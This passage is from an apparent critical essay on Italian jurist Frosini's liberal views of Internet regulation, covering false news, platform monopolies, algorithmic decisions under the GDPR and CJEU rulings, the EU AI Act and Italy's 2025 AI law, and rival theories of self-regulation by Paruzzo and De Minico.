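Frosini applies the same liberal approach to false news. In 2020 he rejected the idea that an independent authority should certify the quality of news online. He argued that false stories have always existed and that the Internet offers competing sources that help to expose them. He relied on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in a 1919 dissent that the best test of truth is whether an idea wins acceptance in the market.

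Three years later he took the problem more seriously. He separated false news from disinformation, a wider phenomenon that he considers an attack on freedom of information. Disinformation spreads faster online, where only the user checks it. His remedy was still to increase the number of sources.

That remedy depends on a working market, but Frosini concedes in the same article that the market has a serious problem. He puts Google's share of search advertising at 88%, Facebook's share of social network traffic on mobile devices at 77%, and Amazon's share of e-books at 74%, and calls all three monopolies. He gives no source, year or country for the figures. He fears that such companies could influence the market in ideas as well as goods, and quotes Brandeis, the co-author of the right to be let alone, on the danger that large centres of private power pose to a free people. He wants more competition,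 so that new firms can enter without the giants crushing them.

However, adding more sources is different from increasing competition between platforms. Readers can already choose among thousands of news sites, but they often reach them through a search engine or social network that controls what appears first. Adding more sites would not reduce that control. New search engines and social networks might, but Frosini does not explain how they would get started when existing companies already hold most of the users and their data.

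Neither the second edition nor the 2019 Spanish translation seems to have attracted a review. Frosini restated the argument in Spanish in *Constitucionalismo tecnológico* (Frosini, 2022), published in a Brazilian law journal. The article shows that his ideas reached Latin America, but not what lawyers there made of them. Readers who want a serious alternative to his view of platforms have to turn to other Italian books on the subject.

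Paruzzo's *I sovrani della rete* ("The sovereigns of the network", 2022) starts from the same concern about private power but reaches a very different conclusion. She cites figures from Italy's communications regulator that put the big platforms' revenues at 692 billion euros in 2018, and adds that only 18 countries have a larger gross domestic product. The comparison exaggerates, since revenue counts all sales and GDP only the value added, but her argument does not depend on it. She holds that the platforms exercise cultural and political power as well as economic power. They govern access to information through their terms of use and decide how much freedom to allow their users.

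For Paruzzo, constitutions exist to limit power, and they should do so even when the power is private. In past centuries the main threat to liberty came from the state. She thinks the urgent task today is to find defences against companies that can sometimes influence society more than states do.

She also draws the opposite lesson from television to Frosini, who remembers a scare that came to little. She points to the Italian Constitutional Court, which confronted the legislature over broadcasting from the 1970s. In her reading, those disputes had already made clear that a broadcaster exercises power as well as a freedom. If that was true of a television channel, it is hard to see why it should not be true of Facebook.

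Paruzzo therefore wants elected politicians to replace the platforms' self-regulation with public rules. She discusses making algorithms open to scrutiny, and treats the data that companies hold as a barrier to new competitors, the obstacle Frosini leaves out. She also considers structural separation, which would stop a company from using its strength in one market to dominate another. Separation could serve Frosini's aim of letting new firms in, but Google's competitors cannot impose it, so it would require the kind of public intervention he distrusts.

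## The third edition of 2023: algorithms, artificial intelligence and European regulation

Frosini set out his view of artificial intelligence in two articles, and his footnotes suggest that little of it, if any, went into the third edition. In 2023 he cites the book when he writes about access, the right to be forgotten or online democracy, but on AI he cites other articles, mainly *L'orizzonte giuridico dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Frosini, 2022). *L'ordine giuridico del digitale*, the 2023 article, repeats long passages from the 2022 one and adds a plan for governing the Internet as a whole.

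As with computer freedom, Frosini starts from his father's work. In 1968 Vittorio Frosini opened a book on cybernetics and law with a chapter on "artificial law", meaning legal reasoning by machine. He expected such reasoning to be perfectly objective and free of passion. His son calls the book prophetic and thinks algorithms can help to improve court rulings and produce neutral administrative acts. He describes them as able to decide "autonomously and impartially".

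Impartiality is the weak point, because a program that learns from past decisions can copy the prejudices behind them, even though it has no passions of its own. If a bank has spent years refusing loans to people from one neighbourhood, a program trained on its files will tend to do the same. The constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini, whose argument Frosini summarises, compares this with an error David Hume found in theories of natural law, that of deriving what ought to be from what is. Social reality is often unjust, so an algorithm that turns it into a rule may be unconstitutional in its structure.

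Simoncini proposes a principle of constitutional precaution, adapted from environmental law. Under this principle, uncertainty about a technology's possible harm does not justify leaving it unregulated, and the law should protect constitutional rights before developers build the application. Beniamino Caravita, another constitutional lawyer, wants people to have access to an algorithm so that they can check what data it started from and how its makers framed the problem.

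### Whether the courts can correct algorithms

Frosini replies "All true, all fair", but says these fears come from viewing the problem as a domestic lawyer would. He argues that AI is a worldwide matter and already operates in countries whose constitutions protect human dignity. If an algorithm violated someone's rights there, he says, the established constitutional guarantees would deal with it, like antibodies.

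The comparison to antibodies reveals a problem in Frosini's argument, since antibodies mostly form after an infection. Simoncini wants protection before anyone uses the program, while Frosini's remedy comes afterwards. Frosini therefore accepts the precautionary principle without explaining why the later remedy makes it unnecessary.

His Italian evidence is four 2019 judgments by the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. He concludes from them that an algorithm is a rule made by people, and that a judge can examine every part of the automated process. The cases concerned software that the Ministry of Education used to assign teachers to posts, sometimes far from home and with little regard for their preferences. In the first judgment, no. 2270, the court found for the teachers.

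This is good evidence that courts can review an algorithm. But the judges also insisted that the administration make the workings of the software knowable, as Caravita demands, so the judgments support his position at least as much as Frosini's. They also show how late a remedy can come, since the hiring plan behind the first case dated from 2015 and the ruling came in April 2019. A duty to test and publish the program beforehand might have spared some of the teachers the move.

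Frosini considers talk of "algocracy", or a dictatorship of the algorithm, catchy but exaggerated. He says that anyone who fears algorithms can limit their use by statute, provided the limits do not sterilise them. He gives two examples, a French law of 2016 and a New York City law of 2018. The second is a weak example, because it only set up a task force to recommend how the city should handle automated decisions.

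He also relies on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. Frosini calls the article a brake on the algorithm's power over human choices. But in the 2022 article he also lists as a problem that the GDPR restricts only decisions taken *solely* by machine. A company could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

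The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay a loan. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything, while the bank could say it did not know how the score worked.

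In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the credit agency claimed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to show the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the customer's interest against the agency's.

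Both rulings bear out Frosini's confidence in judges. They give less support to his case against detailed legislation, because the Court relied on specific provisions of the GDPR, including one that entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Deriving a duty to explain a phone company's credit check from human dignity alone would have been much harder.

Frosini thinks the GDPR is unsuited to AI. It relies largely on people consenting to a particular use of their data, and he agrees with the jurist Giusella Finocchiaro that this no longer matches how data circulate. The regulation also excludes anonymous data, which AI uses heavily. He ends the 2022 article by suggesting, as what he calls a provocation, that AI might regulate privacy instead. An algorithm would look for sensitive data processed without consent, then block the processing or trigger a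 penalty. But this would still rely on consent, which he has just found inadequate, and anyone penalised would want to know how the algorithm reached its conclusion.

### The AI Act

Frosini's main target is the draft of the European Union's AI Act that the Commission published in April 2021. He counts 89 recitals (the numbered reasons that precede an EU law), 85 articles and 9 annexes, and complains that even a lawyer can get lost in them. He adds that Article 4 has 44 paragraphs. These are actually the definitions in Article 3, and the law would not be easier to apply without them.

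Frosini would prefer a short law of principles that promotes research more than it threatens penalties. He follows Bruno Leoni, a liberal legal theorist who feared that majorities would use legislation to destroy liberty, and he describes the demand for detailed regulation of AI as a new form of statism. He also argues that technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His model for keeping rules current is Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions by government, which provides for a review every six months. The European draft offered "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test a product under supervision with temporary exemptions from the ordinary rules, but he rightly says that this is different from regularly reviewing the rules themselves.

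The speed of change is a fair argument for revising a law often, but it does not determine how detailed the law should be between revisions. Frosini usually criticises particular clauses for being too vague. He accepts the ban on systems that manipulate people subliminally, but objects that the draft prohibited public authorities from scoring citizens' social behaviour only "in principle". The draft also barred the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, except where strictly necessary to find victims or prevent a specific danger. He notes that this exception "could mean a lot" and warns that such discretion could turn into arbitrary power.

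This is his best criticism of the draft, but it counts against his own remedy, because to leave the police less discretion a legislator must specify when they may use the system and who must authorise it. The adopted Act does some of this, with an annex that lists the crimes for which the police may use live identification to look for a suspect. The Act also extends the ban on social scoring to private companies.

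The final text is accordingly longer than the one Frosini counted, with 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes. The additions include a right to a clear explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on certain high-risk AI systems, which partly provides what Caravita wanted. Readers who share Frosini's preference for brevity will find the Act worse than the draft, though his worry about police discretion is a reason to consider parts of it better.

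In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026, and lightening some duties for smaller companies. This supports Frosini's prediction that the law would be hard to apply. However, one reason for the proposed delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies were waiting for more detail about how to comply, and a law of principles would not have given them that.

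Italy's own AI law, no. 132 of 2025, is closer to what he had in mind. It begins with general principles, such as transparency and respect for human decisions, and allows up to one billion euros of public investment in AI and related technologies. It also leaves the interpretation of the law and the assessment of evidence to judges, which limits how far his father's artificial law could help them. But the Italian law can be brief partly because the EU's AI Act contains the detailed rules. It adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act, so it is not an alternative to it. It also does more than promote AI, making it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, with a sentence of up to five years.

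Frosini quotes with approval Antonio D'Aloia, a constitutional lawyer who says that AI needs a constitutional response like the one that followed the industrial revolution. The precedent is awkward for Frosini because states wrote social rights into their constitutions but also passed long statutes on working hours, factory safety and insurance, and sent inspectors to enforce them.

### The Internet as a legal order

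Frosini argues that if Europe legislated less, rules that grow out of what users do would govern the Internet. This view goes back to "Internet come ordinamento giuridico" ("The Internet as a legal order"), a 2014 essay that he reprinted in the book. He restated it in 2023, describing the Internet as a legal order with its own mixture of order and disorder, in which individuals are sovereign in exercising their freedoms.

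He takes the idea from "Law and Borders", a 1996 article by two American lawyers, David Johnson and David Post. They argued that lawyers should treat cyberspace as "a distinct place for purposes of legal analysis", with a border between it and the physical world, and that its inhabitants could develop ways of governing themselves. Frosini adds a parallel with the *lex mercatoria*, the customs by which medieval merchants regulated their trade, and calls the online version *lex informatica*.

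Under this scheme, users would regulate themselves, and state law would support them when they asked for it or needed it. Frosini calls this co-regulation and compares it to subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot manage. He admits that his approach may seem illusory and too optimistic. He writes that it may oblige him to sit among the dissenters, but that all the other seats are taken.

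Giovanna De Minico, who also defends a right to a fast connection, makes the fullest case against this kind of theory in "Internet e le sue regole" ("The Internet and its rules"), her chapter in *Processi politici e nuove tecnologie*, edited by Calamo Specchia (2024). She calls the Internet the largest public space in history, wants as little compulsory regulation as possible, and grants that people are more inclined to obey rules they have set themselves. But she thinks nobody has shown that self-regulation can produce a fair order from nothing.

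Her main reason is inequality. An agreement balances the parties' interests if they start out as equals, but otherwise the stronger party steers the negotiation, and children, ordinary users and new companies lose. This also weakens the parallel with merchants, who could bargain with one another and stop dealing with a cheat, whereas a person opening a Facebook account can only accept the company's terms or go without.

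De Minico gives the example of an Italian code on the Internet and minors. The service providers wrote it without involving the other side, and it favoured them. Its penalties were weak, such as losing the right to display a quality mark, and the code gradually fell out of use without making children any safer. The example shows the risk of letting companies write the rules meant to restrain them, though one failure does not prove that all such codes will fail.

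Her second objection, which would apply even to a well-meant code, is that private parties may bind themselves but have no authority to bind outsiders. Voters cannot remove an industry association that makes bad rules, as they can a parliament. Publishing the association's deliberations or inviting outsiders to take part does not change this.

De Minico therefore sees the Internet as a derived legal order, whose rules bind everybody only if a higher legal order recognises them. She rejects the view that it is an original order, which owes its authority to nobody else. Like Frosini, she uses the word co-regulation, but she reverses his sequence, in which users make the rules and call on the state when they need it. In her version the law first sets the aims and the essential rules, and private codes fill in the rest.

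Her recent example was the AI Act. While the EU institutions were negotiating over foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products run, one proposal was to leave them to codes of conduct. In November 2023 a group of scholars objected that self-regulating companies might put profits before public safety, and that companies that took their codes seriously would lose out to competitors that did not. The final Act imposed binding rules on the models, with some special provisions.

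Her own theory has a large gap, however. She concludes that neither a state nor the EU is the ideal lawmaker for the Internet, because a site banned in one country can move its server to another, and she gives the job to the international community, in a form still to be designed. Cassese (2026), in *Big Tech tra diritto e paradossi*, describes the same mismatch today between private, universal digital empires and the public, European rules that might restrain them. Until a world legislator exists, the practical alternative to European rules will often be rules written by the companies themselves.

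The third edition does not seem to have been reviewed, but another Italian jurist commented briefly on the 2023 article. De Vivo (2023) had been preparing a paper on the same theme for a conference in Paris, and explains in a footnote where the two differ. De Vivo thinks order comes from the use of algorithms, both on the network and outside it, rather than from the network itself. This difference matters because Frosini can call users sovereign if their habits create the order, but if algorithms create it, much of the power to make rules belongs to whoever designs them, and users mostly adapt.

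### Competition and the European rules

Frosini wants to reduce the power of the largest companies by making room for competitors. He has a serious argument that regulation can instead strengthen them. Google can pay a department of lawyers to handle the GDPR, while a small European firm struggles with the paperwork. He quotes Thomas Ramge and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who write that the regulation is helping the digital giants increase their power.

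The argument works less well against the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which Frosini includes in his complaint about the volume of European rules. Its obligations apply to a handful of very large platforms and not to small firms. Among other things, the act forbids these platforms to rank their own services above competitors' and requires them to let users take their data elsewhere. These rules are meant to open a market, and Frosini objects to their length and complexity without explaining how he would get the same result.

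He speaks more warmly of the American approach. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely frees platforms from liability for what users post, and he finds "a liberal flavour" in it. It protects new companies from ruinous lawsuits, but Google and Facebook became dominant while it was in force, so it cannot be enough to keep a market competitive.

In *Per una tecnologia amica della Costituzione*, the introduction to a collection of her essays, De Minico expects such dominance to last because users supply more data every day, whereas a monopoly over a natural resource ends when the resource runs out. She suggests that competition authorities, besides stopping the abuse, could order a company to share data with its rivals.

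Competition law already contains the kind of short principle Frosini prefers. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Frosini cites a 2021 judgment under it that recognised Google as "superdominant", in a case the Commission had begun investigating in 2010. He admits that the antitrust authorities have intervened only weakly, and the EU wrote the Digital Markets Act largely because cases under Article 102 took so long.
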